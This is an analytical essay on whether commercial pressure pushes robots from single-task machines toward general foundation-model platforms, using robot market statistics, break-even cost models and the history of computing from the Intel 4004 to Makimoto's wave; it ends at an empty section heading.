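# Does commercial pressure turn task-specific robots into general foundation-model platforms?

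## What makes a robot task-specific or general?

A robot is a programmed machine that moves itself, or handles and positions other things, with some degree of autonomy. Most robots at work in 2026 do one job, such as welding a seam or stacking boxes at the end of a packing line, in a place that engineers have arranged for that job. Several companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) models meant to run many kinds of robot on many jobs, and some people expect robots to become general-purpose, as computers did. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, made that comparison in *On the Horizon* (April 2026), writing that robotics has followed computing from devices that perform a single task to devices that can perform many.

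GAO made the comparison in one sentence and did not explain how computers became general. Its staff had reviewed the literature and interviewed eleven experts on three technologies (robots, brain implants and the removal of space debris), and they presented all three as examples of the same move from special to general use. Looking about ten years ahead, they said robots will learn unprogrammed tasks if the field keeps to its present course. The comparison is therefore a fairly loose hypothesis. It can be tested against the histories of computing, factory automation and vehicles, and against the robots that customers are paying for now.

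By one official definition, factory robots are already general. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, follows the international standard ISO 8373, which defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". Müller (2025) explains in *World Robotics 2025* that "reprogrammable" means someone can change the robot's motions without altering the mechanism, and "multipurpose" means someone can adapt it to a different application by altering the mechanism. GAO's staff, however, call the same kind of machine task-specific. Both descriptions are reasonable because they apply to different layers of the robot: its body, its control software, the product as installed, and the use for which it is approved.

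### One welding robot, four layers

Take a standard jointed arm that a factory has bought to weld one joint on one car part.

Its body is general because the same arm, with another tool on the end, could spray paint, load a machine tool or fill pallets, within the limits of its reach and strength. In the ISO vocabulary, the tool is not part of the arm. IFR's list of applications for such arms includes die-casting, surgery and bartending.

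The robot's software is partly general and partly task-specific. The controller will accept any program, but the program it runs is a fixed set of instructions for a single job, telling the arm how to move and when to switch the torch on and off. These instructions contain no knowledge of welding, so if the part arrives two centimetres out of place, the torch still follows the old path unless someone has added a sensor and the code to use it.

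Once installed, the robot is specific to its task. Somebody has to mount the torch, build a fixture that holds each part in the same position, put up a fence, wire the gate so that opening it stops the arm, and test the whole setup. Factories often hire a system integrator for this. System integrators buy robots and other equipment and build them into finished work cells. The cost of fitting a robot into a workplace, including tooling, programming, guarding and testing, is called its integration cost.

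European machinery law ties a robot's compliance to a specific use. The Machinery Directive (EUR-Lex, 2019) uses the term "partly completed machinery" for assemblies that are almost machines but cannot in themselves perform a specific application, and a bare arm fits that description. The newer Machinery Regulation, also on EUR-Lex, defines machinery proper as linked parts "joined together for a specific application". The CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules, therefore goes on the robot application, as one factory-equipment supplier tells its customers. For most machinery, the manufacturer makes this declaration without outside approval, but it must still make it for a stated use.

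If the owner wants the arm to work on a second joint on the same part, it needs a new program, possibly a new fixture, and a review of the risk assessment. Switching the arm to stacking boxes requires a new gripper, program, layout and risk assessment, so the owner can reuse little besides the arm itself.

A robot vacuum and a humanoid, a robot with roughly human shape, come out differently:

| Layer | Welding arm | Robot vacuum | Humanoid in a workplace |
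|---|---|---|---|
| Body | General | Specific to floors | General by design |
| Control software | One program for one joint | Specific to cleaning, but copes with unfamiliar rooms | Mostly narrow so far, often with a human operator |
| Installed product | One fenced cell | Most homes, with little setting up | Usually a specialised application |
| Approved use | Welding that part | Household floor cleaning | Depends on the site; safety standards are still an obstacle |

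The vacuum does a narrow task in a broad range of surroundings. Its maker sells the same machine into homes with entirely different floor plans, and the only integration needed is for the buyer to take it out of the box. The welding cell is narrow in both task and surroundings. A robot's operating scope is the stated tasks, places and conditions in which it may work, and it is useful to ask which of these a supposedly general robot has widened. Widening any of them adds to the safety evidence that someone must provide. GAO observed that developers cannot practically test a robot in every environment where it may end up.

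Of the three, humanoids are intended for the widest range of tasks, and their makers chose the body for its flexibility. But most of their current applications "remain specialized" and often need a person to control the robot remotely, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). A humanoid that spends its shift moving bins from one rack to one conveyor is doing a single task, much like the welding arm.

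### What a general model adds

The recent case for general robots rests mostly on software. Programmers used to divide robot software into modules for perceiving, planning and moving, and tailor each module to a task. A foundation model, such as the kind behind chatbots, is a large AI model that developers train on broad and varied data and then adapt to many uses. Developers train a robot foundation model on varied data, often from several kinds of robot, and then adapt it to control different robots or do different tasks. One type, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements.

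A robot's embodiment is its particular body, including its arms, hands, sensors and way of moving. Picking up a cup takes different motor commands with a two-fingered gripper than with a five-fingered hand, so a model that has only controlled one may be of little use for the other. Fine-tuning means training a general model further on a small dataset from one task or one robot. GAO compares it to a person learning a new skill quickly by drawing on a lifetime of experience.

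Developers hope to achieve transfer, which means that a model does well with objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were absent from its training data. GAO's staff say recent models have enabled robots to clean kitchens and bedrooms without knowing the layout beforehand. They also warn that such robots may do worse in situations that their training data did not represent. Both can be true, so the extent of transfer has to be measured.

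A general model can end up in a task-specific product. GAO's illustration of fine-tuning starts with a generalist model and ends with a robot that can cook specific dishes. The developer could fairly call its technology general, since the same model might also run a laundry robot, but a restaurant that buys the robot is still getting a cooking robot.

A general model does not by itself remove the need for the fixture, the fence and the risk assessment, but it might reduce these requirements. If a model can find a part by camera wherever it lies, the factory may not need the fixture. If an operator can set up a new job with a few demonstrations, the factory may need fewer hours from an integrator. Lowering integration costs in this way is the most plausible route from a general model to a robot that a customer can move between jobs in practice.

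### Which kind dominates today

An estimated 5 million industrial robots were working worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, and IFR expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. Müller explains that, outside Japan, IFR estimates the working stock by adding up twelve years of installations, assuming that every robot retires after twelve years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that fifteen years might be more accurate, but some recent low-cost robots may last less than five.

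All of these machines have general bodies, partly because IFR mostly excludes other kinds. It generally leaves out dedicated robots, which are designed for and controlled by a special machine, such as equipment for loading machine tools or assembling circuit boards. It also leaves out automated storage systems. The 5 million figure therefore understates specialised automation, and we can't tell from it by how much.

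Suppliers report robot arms by application, with separate classes for jobs such as arc welding, spot welding and palletising. These classes show the job an arm was sold for, but not how many owners later gave their arms a different one. Many arms may keep the same job, since 47% of the 542,076 robots installed in 2024, by Müller's figures, went to the electronics and automotive industries, where long runs of similar products are common.

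For service robots, which do useful work for people or equipment and mostly operate outside manufacturing, IFR reports sales rather than the number in use. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. In the previous year's edition, IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025), machines for domestic tasks such as floor cleaning and lawn mowing were by far the largest consumer group. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,500 transported goods. Sales of full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 centimetres, were about 7,000. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year, so IFR advises against comparing editions, but the differences between the categories are large enough to hold despite this limitation. For each full-size humanoid sold in 2025, factories installed some 85 industrial robots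 and households bought several thousand consumer robots.

So a working robot is usually either a general-purpose arm in a task-specific cell or a specialised appliance that works nearly anywhere. If robots are following computers towards generality, installed robots have not gone far.

### Three kinds of commercial pressure

People who expect general robots often say that the market will demand them, and that market includes at least three groups that want different things.

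Developers want to spread costs across products. A company that writes control software for one job has to recover the expense from buyers with that job. If the same model, simulator or arm can go into ten products, each has to cover only part of its cost. The incentive looks strong in service robotics, where IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) counts 944 producers, 80% of them with no more than 500 employees. Few firms of that size can afford to develop everything themselves. But developers can get the full benefit of sharing bodies and software even if every finished product still does one job.

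Customers want work done more cheaply or more flexibly. IFR's reference page *Industrial Robots* lists flexibility as a reason for buying robots, along with quality, output, worker safety and cost. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* reports the federation's view that demand for versatile robots is accelerating. IFR represents the companies that sell robots, so its claim about demand needs support from orders. The evidence that customers want easier installation is better. Müller reports that many smaller firms lack the engineering skills needed to deploy a robot, such as machine vision or process design, and that the supply of integrators is often the bottleneck.

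General robots are one answer to that, but there are others. Integrators already sell pre-configured cells for standard jobs, which can make automation profitable even in small production runs. Customers can also rent. The fleet of robots on rental or subscription grew by 31%, according to IFR's 2025 release, and this is now the dominant business model for transport and logistics robots in the United States. A customer who can return a one-job robot when the job ends has less reason to pay extra for one that could also do the next job. But the rental company would prefer a more general robot that it can lease to anybody.

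Investors favour companies that aim at large markets. The worldwide market for industrial robot installations reached a record $16.7 billion, according to The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026). A start-up with a better welding robot competes for part of that market, while one that promises a robot for any manual job can tell investors that its potential market is the world's wage bill. The second pitch can raise more money even if it is much less likely to come true, so investors can fund general robots well before customers want them. This may be happening with humanoids. IFR describes massive attention to them and, in the same release, the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry. Announcements, funding rounds and subsidised trials are therefore weak evidence of what customers want.

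In the sense that matters for all three groups, a general platform is a product that many buyers adapt to different jobs without redesigning it. A task-specific robot is one that its makers designed, programmed and got approved for one job or a narrow family of jobs. We can judge whether commercial pressure turns task-specific robots into general platforms by observing whether customers who pay the full cost, including integration, choose the general platform when both kinds of robot can do a job, and whether they then use it for other jobs.

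Repeat orders after a trial would be evidence that commercial pressure is turning task-specific robots into general platforms, as would owners moving a robot to a second job without paying for another integration project. If developers share models but customers keep buying machines for single jobs, the pressure has made the technology general but left the product task-specific, which differs from the result GAO's comparison suggests. If orders stop once sellers no longer use investors' money to fund discounts, then the discounts were creating the demand.

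Even if robots are clearly becoming more general, commercial pressure may not be the cause. Better models alone might explain the change, with no particular push from buyers or investors. Older industries can help separate these two explanations, because makers of computers, factory equipment and vehicles also had to share costs, satisfy customers and persuade investors, but worked with very different technology.

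## When does one general product beat many specialised ones?

A specialised machine usually costs more to develop for a given job than a general robot costs to adapt, but less per unit of work. The developer of a box-stacking machine has to pay for new mechanics, software and tests, but can leave out every joint, motor and sensor that stacking doesn't require. A general robot has parts that go unused in any one job, but adapting it to a new job may take little more than a gripper and some training data. Which is cheaper depends on how many machines all customers together need for that job.

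For *n* machines, the specialised route costs its development plus *n* times its unit cost. The general route costs the adaptation plus *n* times its own unit cost. Unit cost here means everything it takes to put one machine to work, including integration. The two totals are equal at the break-even volume:

*n* = (specialised development cost − cost of adapting the platform) ÷ (general unit cost − specialised unit cost)

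Below this volume the general robot is cheaper, and above it the specialised one is.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a specialised machine costs $20 million to develop and $50,000 a unit, while a general robot costs $1 million to adapt and $90,000 a unit. The specialised machine costs $19 million more to develop but $40,000 less per unit, so it breaks even at 475 units. If total demand for this job is 300 machines, the general robot is cheaper, but at 3,000 a company can profit from designing a specialised one.

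If the general robot works at half the speed, each job needs two. The general route then costs $180,000 for work that one $50,000 machine could do, so the gap widens to $130,000 and the break-even volume falls to about 146. The comparison depends on the cost of the work, so a slow general robot can lose to a specialised machine even in quite a small market.

The first calculation also left out the cost of developing the platform. Suppose its developer spent $200 million and expects to sell it for twenty tasks, so each task must cover $10 million. At the original speed, the break-even volume drops from 475 to 225. If the platform sells for only ten tasks, each must cover $20 million, and the general route loses at every volume because it costs more both to develop and per unit. The platform's cost for one task therefore depends on how many other tasks it is sold for. A company with investors'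 money can leave this share of the development cost out of its prices for a while, and customers will then choose as if the threshold were still 475.

In the original example, break-even depends more on the general robot's unit cost than on the cost of adapting it. Cutting the adaptation cost from $1 million to nothing raises break-even only to 500, whereas cutting the unit cost to $70,000 doubles it to 950. At a unit cost of $50,000 or below, the general robot is cheaper at any volume. Mass production could lower the unit cost that far, because a platform maker builds one machine for many jobs and can spread the cost of its factory over all of them.

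### When sales pay for improvement

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the term "general purpose technology" for a product with uses in many industries, whose sales can fund improvements that lead to more sales, for decades. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes this cycle for computer chips. The first computers were so expensive that only a few users, such as the military, could justify buying them. Their purchases paid for better and cheaper chips, which attracted more industries, whose purchases paid for the next improvement. Many products go through a similar cycle for a few years, until improvement becomes too difficult or the market stops growing. For chips the cycle lasted decades, and Intel alone eventually spent $183 billion on research and new factories in ten years.

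The cycle can also run backwards. When improvement slows, customers replace their machines less often and some switch to specialised products, which leaves less revenue to pay for the next improvement.

Thompson and Spanuth use the electric motor to show that being useful for many jobs isn't enough to keep the cycle going. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company offered a universal home motor for $11.50 that customers could attach to appliances they already owned. But powerful motors stayed expensive, so no single design could serve every appliance. Manufacturers ended up building a different motor into each, from 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 in a blender.

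Robots could become general products or stay specialised. *Integrators and Robot Adoption* (Békés, Bonfiglioli et al., 2025) notes that many people regard robotics as a general purpose technology, yet fewer than 2% of manufacturing firms use it. The label describes what robots could do across the economy. The cycle works only if sales to current users fund improvements large enough to bring in the other firms.

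### A jump now or steady improvement later

The break-even formula compares two products that don't change, while Thompson and Spanuth's model accounts for improvement over time. In the model, a buyer chooses between a universal processor and one designed for a single kind of calculation. The specialised chip starts out faster, but its speed stays fixed until the buyer replaces it. It also costs more because fewer buyers share its design cost. For the same money, the buyer could get several universal chips in succession, each faster than the last.

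Let *T* be the number of years over which the two options cost the same. The specialised chip wins if it does more work in that time, which requires its initial speed-up to be at least

(e^(*rT*) − 1) ÷ *rT*, where *r* = ln(1 + yearly improvement of universal chips).

This expression is the average speed of the universal chips over the whole period, relative to the first one. The period itself depends on the volume, *N*:

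*T* = (*m* ÷ 2) × (1 + design cost ÷ (*k* × *N*))

Here *m* is how long a buyer keeps a universal chip, and *k* is the cost of producing one chip of either kind. The 2 comes from assuming that production is half the cost of a universal chip. Thompson and Spanuth set *m* at four years, *k* at $50 and the design cost at $30 million.

In a run of 83,000 specialised chips, the design cost adds about $361 to each chip, bringing its total cost to $411, compared with $100 for a universal chip. One specialised chip therefore costs about as much as four universal chips, which would last about 16 years if used one after another. If universal chips improve by 48% a year, their average speed over those 16 years is roughly 100 times the starting speed. The specialised chip has to be about 100 times faster than the first universal chip to match that average.

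| Speed-up from specialising | Break-even volume at 48% improvement a year | Break-even volume at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The two rates are US government estimates of how fast processors' performance per dollar improved in 2000–2004 and 2008–2013. For a market of about 80,000 chips, an application in the first period needed a hundredfold speed-up to justify a specialised chip, while in the second it needed only a twofold one. The threshold fell because buyers had less to gain from waiting for the next universal chip, not because specialised chips had improved relative to universal ones.

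The improvement rates are measured, but the other inputs are rougher because they come from interviews, press reports and a remark by Intel's chief executive. Some of the results are also unrealistic. At 15,000 chips, the formula for *T* gives about 82 years, which is longer than anyone keeps a processor. The low thresholds are therefore good evidence for the direction of the effect, but poor evidence for the exact volume at which a buyer should switch.

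Switching to a new chip can mean rewriting software. At $11 a line, rewriting a 100,000-line program costs about $1 million, and rewriting Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. Thompson and Spanuth point out that this expense discourages moves from general to specialised chips and back again, so a buyer who has already specialised tends to stay specialised. A factory that has paid for a robot cell has a similar reason to keep it.

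The yearly improvement rate for general robots is a guess, but researchers have measured how much data an improvement takes. For *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) screened 327 papers, of which only 13% included any test of scaling. In those, robots' error rates generally fall as a power of the amount of training data. By the median exponent, halving the error rate takes about 24 times the data. The average exponents imply about 6 times the data for tasks like those in training and 87 times for new ones, although the second figure drops to about 25 when they leave out poorly fitting results. The best success rates in their collection averaged 67%, and they say industrial and home users often need 99% or more.

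According to the same analysis, robots improve faster with extra data than language models do, but robot developers start with far less data. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) cites an estimate that the largest datasets from remotely controlled robots hold about a year of experience, while a person would need some 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a vision-language model. One company has since reported 270,000 hours of robot data, or about 31 years.

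### What pooled data is worth

An economy of scope exists when making several products together costs less than making them separately. For robot foundation models, the main source of this saving is pooled training data. If data from folding laundry also helps a robot learn to pack groceries, the developer can use it for both tasks after paying to collect it once.

The best measurement of this saving comes from the Toyota Research Institute. *Physical AI* recounts that the institute's researchers trained a model on many tasks, fine-tuned it on a new one, and compared it in blind trials with models trained only on the new task. The pretrained model matched the others with three to five times less data from that task. GAO says, less precisely, that fine-tuning takes only "modest amounts" of good data.

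The monetary value of the saving is less clear. If the platform in the invented example had cost $4 million to adapt without pooled data and $1 million with it, pooling would have raised the break-even volume from 400 to 475. Single-task data can also be cheap to collect. *Physical AI* describes a study in which four people with hand-held grippers collected enough data in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in unfamiliar places. Pooling would save little money on jobs like these, though a 90% success rate would be too low for most factories.

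Sharing data between different robot bodies helps unevenly. *OXE-AugE* (2025) reports that three earlier projects got better transfer from training on several types of robot than from training on the target robot alone. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026), which reviews some of the same work, notes that the result is often not much better than training on the target robot's own data, probably because cameras and movements differ too much between robots. In *TCP4D* (2026), researchers recorded demonstrations on one two-armed robot and converted them for two others. Adding the pooled data to the converted data raised one robot's average success rate from 30.5% to 72%, but the other's only from 32% to 39%.

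The gains also seem to be largest for robots with little data of their own. In the tests reported in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google's humanoid, for which data was scarce, benefited most from other robots' data, although the company's technique for aligning different robots' motions helped it less than it helped the robot arms. The first additional robot may supply most of the benefit. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), a model that learned from videos of one other robot succeeded on 58.3% of attempts at held-out tasks, compared with 58.9% for a model that learned from videos of four others.

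If that pattern holds generally, a firm with two or three kinds of robot can get much of the benefit of pooling, and no company needs to own a platform for everything. There is some evidence against this. *Physical AI* describes a study of walking robots in which researchers generated about 1,000 bodies in simulation and found that adding bodies improved transfer more than adding data for the existing ones. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) argues for similar variety in robots that handle objects, but notes that researchers haven't yet established how far the gains extend.

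Pooled data can help specialised products too. A company designing a dedicated machine could fine-tune a shared model for it instead of writing the software from scratch. If this cut the specialised development cost in the example from $20 million to $12 million, the break-even volume would fall from 475 to 275. The economy of scope comes from the model, so whether it favours general robots depends on who can license the model and at what price.

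Robots already in use can also supply data, which adds a second loop to the sales cycle, because more robots in use gather more experience and that experience improves the product. *Physical AI* reports that a single robot took about 174 minutes to reach 80% success on its tasks, while four robots learning together took 72. The four were 2.4 times as fast but used about 65% more robot time in total.

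### Integration and downtime

If both kinds of robot need the same integration work (tooling, programming and guarding), its cost adds equally to both unit costs and cancels out of the formula. Integration favours the general robot only if that robot needs less of it than the specialised one. In the original example, a general robot that saved $30,000 of integration per unit would raise the break-even volume from 475 to 1,900.

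Published figures for integration are mostly rules of thumb. Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?* quotes a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, who puts a complete installation at "probably four to six times the robot price". Lanpdt's *Industrial Robot Integration*, an industry blog, puts the arm and its controller at 25–35% of the cost of the cell, which makes the total about three to four times the robot price. For a $50,000 robot, everything else would therefore cost between $93,000 and $250,000, a range several times wider than the $40,000 gap that decides the example. Academic work has not settled the matter, since *Robots and Employment* notes that earlier studies could not account for adoption costs because they lacked data. Its own Japanese data include robot prices by task, but the robot is the smaller part of the total cost.

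There is better evidence on how much firms depend on integrators. Békés and colleagues used tax records of sales between Hungarian firms and found that 95% of firms adopting robots got them through integrators. They explain this as another break-even calculation, made by the customer. An integrator lowers the fixed cost of adopting robots but adds to the price of each one, so only firms working at a large scale do better by importing directly. The firms that used integrators were indeed smaller.

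Customers also face a break-even volume each time they change products. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) calculates the smallest worthwhile batch as the fixed cost plus the switching cost, divided by the margin on each item. In an invented example with a fixed cost of $1,000, a switching cost of $9,000 and a margin of $2, the smallest worthwhile batch is 5,000 items. If a general robot cut the switching cost to $500, it would be 750. The paper assumes that switching costs approach zero as robots become more adaptable. That is plausible for programming, but a heavy part may still need its own gripper and fixture. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, also reports a lack of common standards for integrating research software into factory systems.

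Downtime adds to the cost of whichever robot fails more often. If extra stoppages cost the owner of a general robot $5,000 a year for eight years, they double the $40,000 gap and halve the break-even volume to about 238. *CostNav* (2025) calculates how often a delivery robot can fail before the losses use up its revenue of $3.49 a run. Repairs alone would do so if the robot needed physical help on more than 10.6% of runs. The limit is 9.8% for spoiled food and 0.12% for collisions that seriously injure a pedestrian. Each limit assumes that every other operating cost is zero, so a real business would need lower rates for all three at once. These figures come from a cost model, but they suggest that a general robot that succeeds 90% of the time may be worth much less than a specialised one that succeeds 99% of the time.

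### The value of a second job

A buyer who is unsure how long a job will last may pay extra for a robot that can do something else afterwards. Economists call the value of this flexibility "option value", because the owner can switch the robot to other work but will do so only if it is profitable.

Suppose the job has an even chance of ending halfway through the robot's life. If it does, reusing the general robot would save the owner $45,000 on a new one, but removing and reconditioning it would cost $25,000. The option to reuse it is therefore worth half of the $20,000 difference, or $10,000 a robot, which raises the break-even volume from 475 to about 633. If removal and reconditioning cost more than $45,000, the owner would scrap the robot and the option would be worth nothing. These numbers are also invented, and real ones cannot be obtained from IFR's sales data.

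An owner who converts a conventional robot cell to a second job can reuse little besides the arm, and so keeps perhaps a third of the original investment by Lanpdt's figures. A general model would make the option to reuse a robot more valuable if the second job needed less new tooling, programming and guarding.

Buyers can also get flexibility by renting. In the 2021 version of their article, Thompson and Spanuth suggest that cloud computing companies can finance specialised chips and rent them to users too small to justify buying their own. A robot rental company could do the same with a specialised machine and move it to another customer when the first one's job ends. The rental company carries the risk that the job disappears, but if enough customers need the same job done, it has little need for a robot that can do other jobs.

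## Why did computing move between special and general machines?

Computing has moved in both directions. Offices replaced dedicated word processors with personal computers, and most people who once owned a camera and a satellite navigator now use a phone for both. But the largest buyers of computing power have lately ordered chips that do little besides AI. Cost explains most of these moves, though often the cost of design work, software or delay mattered more than the cost of the machine.

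### The calculator order behind the microprocessor

In April 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom asked Intel, then a young maker of memory chips, for a set of custom chips for a family of desktop calculators. Intel's *Announcing a New Era of Integrated Electronics* gives the order as twelve chips. Ted Hoff, the Intel engineer who looked after Busicom's visiting designers, remembers ten or twelve in the Computer History Museum's *Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor on their contributions to the Intel 4004* (2006), while IEEE Spectrum describes a proposal for eight.

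Hoff was not responsible for the design, but it worried him. Intel had very few people who could design such chips. The target price was also about $6 a chip, and the 40-pin package Busicom wanted alone would cost about $5.

Busicom's engineers had planned separate chips to scan the keyboard, run the display and drive the printer. Hoff noticed that a calculator generally isn't calculating while it reads keys or prints, so a single processor could do all of these jobs by running a program. He and his colleague Stan Mazor reduced the set to four chips: a processor, two kinds of memory and a simple part for extra output lines. Functions that Busicom had expected in the circuits became software. When its engineers asked how a calculator without a printer chip would print negative results in red, Mazor wrote short programs to show them.

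Federico Faggin, who joined Intel in April 1970, turned the plan into working chips by early 1971. One of them, the 4004 processor, was the first commercial microprocessor. Busicom could now produce a different model of calculator by changing the program in memory and keeping the same processor.

Neither company set out to make a general product. Intel made one because it lacked the resources to design a dozen special ones, and at first it had no right to sell the product to anyone but Busicom. Then the calculator market slumped and Busicom asked for a lower price. In May 1971 Intel obtained the rights for every use except calculators. Intel says it gave back Busicom's $60,000 in return, but Hoff doubts that Busicom ever paid it.

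The 4004 was slow for a computer. Hoff says it cost $20 or $30, while about $100 of standard logic parts would make a processor ten to a hundred times faster. In a computer with thousands of dollars' worth of printers and storage attached, it made no sense to give up that much speed to save $70. He and Mazor promoted the chip for lifts, and customers used it in filling stations to record how much fuel each pump had sold. Speed mattered little in these products, and few of them would have sold in large enough numbers to pay for a custom chip. The products were task-specific machines that contained a general chip, much like a welding cell built around a general arm.

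### Word processors, Lisp machines and phones

In the late 1970s a "word processor" usually meant a dedicated computer for typists, from a company such as Wang Laboratories. It was better at the job than early personal computers. A standard Apple II showed only 40 characters to a line and had no lower-case letters. The Apple II was cheaper, but a printer good enough for business letters added $3,000 to $5,000, which closed much of the price gap.

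The IBM PC of 1981 gave software companies a standard screen, keyboard and disk to write for. Their word-processing programs mostly copied the dedicated machines, and MultiMate, one of the most popular with large companies, closely imitated Wang's. By the mid-1980s many offices were switching to personal computers because they had become about as good at word processing, cost less and could also run spreadsheets. Wang filed for bankruptcy in 1992, according to the Computer History Museum's *Wang Laboratories*, although late products and a botched succession had also hurt the company.

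Lisp machines lost to general computers in a similar way. Lisp is a programming language that AI researchers favoured, and around 1980 Symbolics began building computers with processors designed for it. Its co-founder Dan Weinreb explains the company's decline (Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*). Programmers found ways to run Lisp on ordinary workstations, less well than on a Symbolics machine but well enough for most purposes. Those workstations ran the Unix operating system, which had a lot of other software, so a customer could spread the cost of one computer over many uses. Workstation makers also bought processors from Intel, Motorola and IBM, whose chips became faster and cheaper more quickly than Symbolics could improve its own.

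Symbolics hoped other companies would write applications for its machines, but only the design-software firm ICAD ever made a product that ran exclusively on them. Symbolics eventually stopped competing with the big chip makers and sold a plug-in board built around another company's processor. Weinreb also blames the collapse of interest in AI, cuts in military research funding, quarrels among managers and long leases on offices it turned out not to need. Symbolics might have failed even with better hardware, so its failure is weaker evidence against special machines than it first appears.

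Phones took on the functions of cameras and satellite navigators because the devices shared so many parts. A phone already had a screen, a battery, a processor, memory and a radio. Its maker could add a camera with an image sensor and a small lens, and navigation with a satellite receiver and map software. Anyone who bought a separate camera paid for a second screen, battery and processor, and had to carry a second device. Early phone cameras took poor pictures, but once they were good enough for snapshots, most people had little reason to buy a separate camera.

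The phone's sensor and receiver are still specialised parts, so the phone became general partly by putting specialised hardware in one device. A welding arm and a robot vacuum have much less in common than a phone and a camera, so a robot maker would save much less by combining them.

### Makimoto's wave

The best-known theory of these swings comes from Tsugio Makimoto, who ran chip factories for Hitachi. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Tsugio Makimoto* (2009), he recalls being demoted after a glut of memory chips in 1986 lost his division a great deal of money. The demotion gave him time to look back over his career, and he concluded that the chip industry alternates between standard and custom products about every ten years. David Manners, a journalist at *Electronics Weekly*, named the pattern "Makimoto's Wave" in 1991.

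| Years | Direction | Leading products, according to Makimoto | When he assigned the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1967 | Standard | Interchangeable transistors | In 1987, looking back |
| 1967–1977 | Custom | Chips for calculators and watches | In 1987, looking back |
| 1977–1987 | Standard | Microprocessors and memory | In 1987, looking back |
| 1987–1997 | Custom | Application-specific chips | In 1987, as the trend was starting |
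| 1997–2007 | Standard | Chips that the customer configures | In 1987, as a forecast |
| 2007–2017 | Custom | Whole systems on one chip, as in phones | By 2013, partway through |
| 2017–2027 | Standard | Very large, flexible chips | By 2013, as a forecast |

*Implications of Makimoto's Wave* (Makimoto, 2013) attributes the shifts between custom and standard chips to customers' conflicting demands. Customers want high performance, low power, a low unit cost and a product unlike their competitors', which favour a custom chip, but they also want a low initial cost, a quick launch and room to change their minds, which favour a standard one.

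In the 1970s, custom chips took too long and cost too much to design for products that sold in small numbers or soon went out of date. A microprocessor cost more per unit because it contained circuits that any given product didn't need, but the buyer avoided the cost of designing a chip. This is the same break-even calculation as for robots, with the cost of delay added. Makimoto had seen the problem at Hitachi, which at one time was working with more than 20 calculator companies. Nearly all of them wanted their own design and kept changing small features.

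Design software then made custom chips cheaper, and in the 1980s the industry moved back towards them. Sellers had their own reason to welcome this, because when every company makes the same memory chip, a surplus makes the price collapse for all of them, as it did in 1986. Later, the cost of tooling for each new custom design rose, which favoured field-programmable chips. These are identical when they leave the factory, and the customer configures their circuits afterwards. Makimoto, in *The Hot Decade of Field Programmable Technologies*, calls them "standardized in manufacturing but customized in application", a description that would also fit a robot arm.

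The wave has a mixed record as a forecast. Its first three periods don't test it, because Makimoto drew the wave to fit them. The fourth isn't a proper test either, because start-ups were already selling application-specific chips when he predicted it. The first proper test is therefore 1997–2007, and he committed himself in advance in a 1991 conference talk with the end date in its title (Makimoto (1991), in *Structural Change of Semiconductor Industry From 1957 to 2007*).

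Makimoto could claim some success, since sales of field-programmable chips did overtake those of gate arrays, an older kind of semi-custom chip. But field-programmable chips never became mainstream, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Makimoto's Wave*, which also reports that many people find the last few swings unconvincing. The chip-design executive Drew Wingard argued that the wave had stalled in its standard phase from the mid-1990s until about 2010 (Wingard (2014), in *Makimoto's Wave Revisited for Multicore SoC Design*). Makimoto himself didn't always follow his chart. While advising Sony in the 2000s, in a period the chart labels standard, he told chip executives that application-specific chips and flash memory, not general-purpose microprocessors, would set new products apart, as eWeek's *Sony* reports.

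Makimoto also changed his view of what would follow 2007. In *Makimoto's Wave*, a column first published between 2006 and 2008, he expected standard and custom chips to grow side by side rather than simply alternate, because technologies and markets had become too varied. By 2013 he had returned to the cycle and extended it to 2027. He predicted a standard phase from 2017 because chips would hold so many circuits that custom design would be too expensive for many applications.

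Custom chips boomed instead. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Other Side Of Makimoto’s Wave* (2019) describes a "huge resurgence" of custom hardware, caused partly by shrinking gains from each new generation of general processors. Thompson and Spanuth's model also predicts a shift to custom hardware when those gains shrink. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Fabless IDMs Redefine The Leading Edge*, Rupert Baines, an executive at the processor-design company Codasip, said that Makimoto's wave "has come to an end for now".

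A defender of the forecast could argue that the period's most important chips were standard products, since Nvidia sells the same programmable AI processors to anyone who can pay. But then the same decade counts as both standard and custom, and a forecast that fits either outcome is little use for predicting timing. The forces Makimoto described are real, but the ten-year cycle looks like a pattern fitted to the industry's first thirty years, with one partly successful prediction afterwards.

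Makimoto himself no longer relies much on the wave. In slides for a semiconductor panel at Japan's education ministry (Makimoto (2024), in *半導体とその応用分野*), it appears only in his career summary. He argues there that new kinds of chip create new markets, and that AI chips will reinvent robotics. He supports this with a 2016 industry forecast that makers would produce 16.58 million AI-equipped industrial robots in 2025. By IFR's count, factories installed a little over 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2025.

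### From games to AI chips

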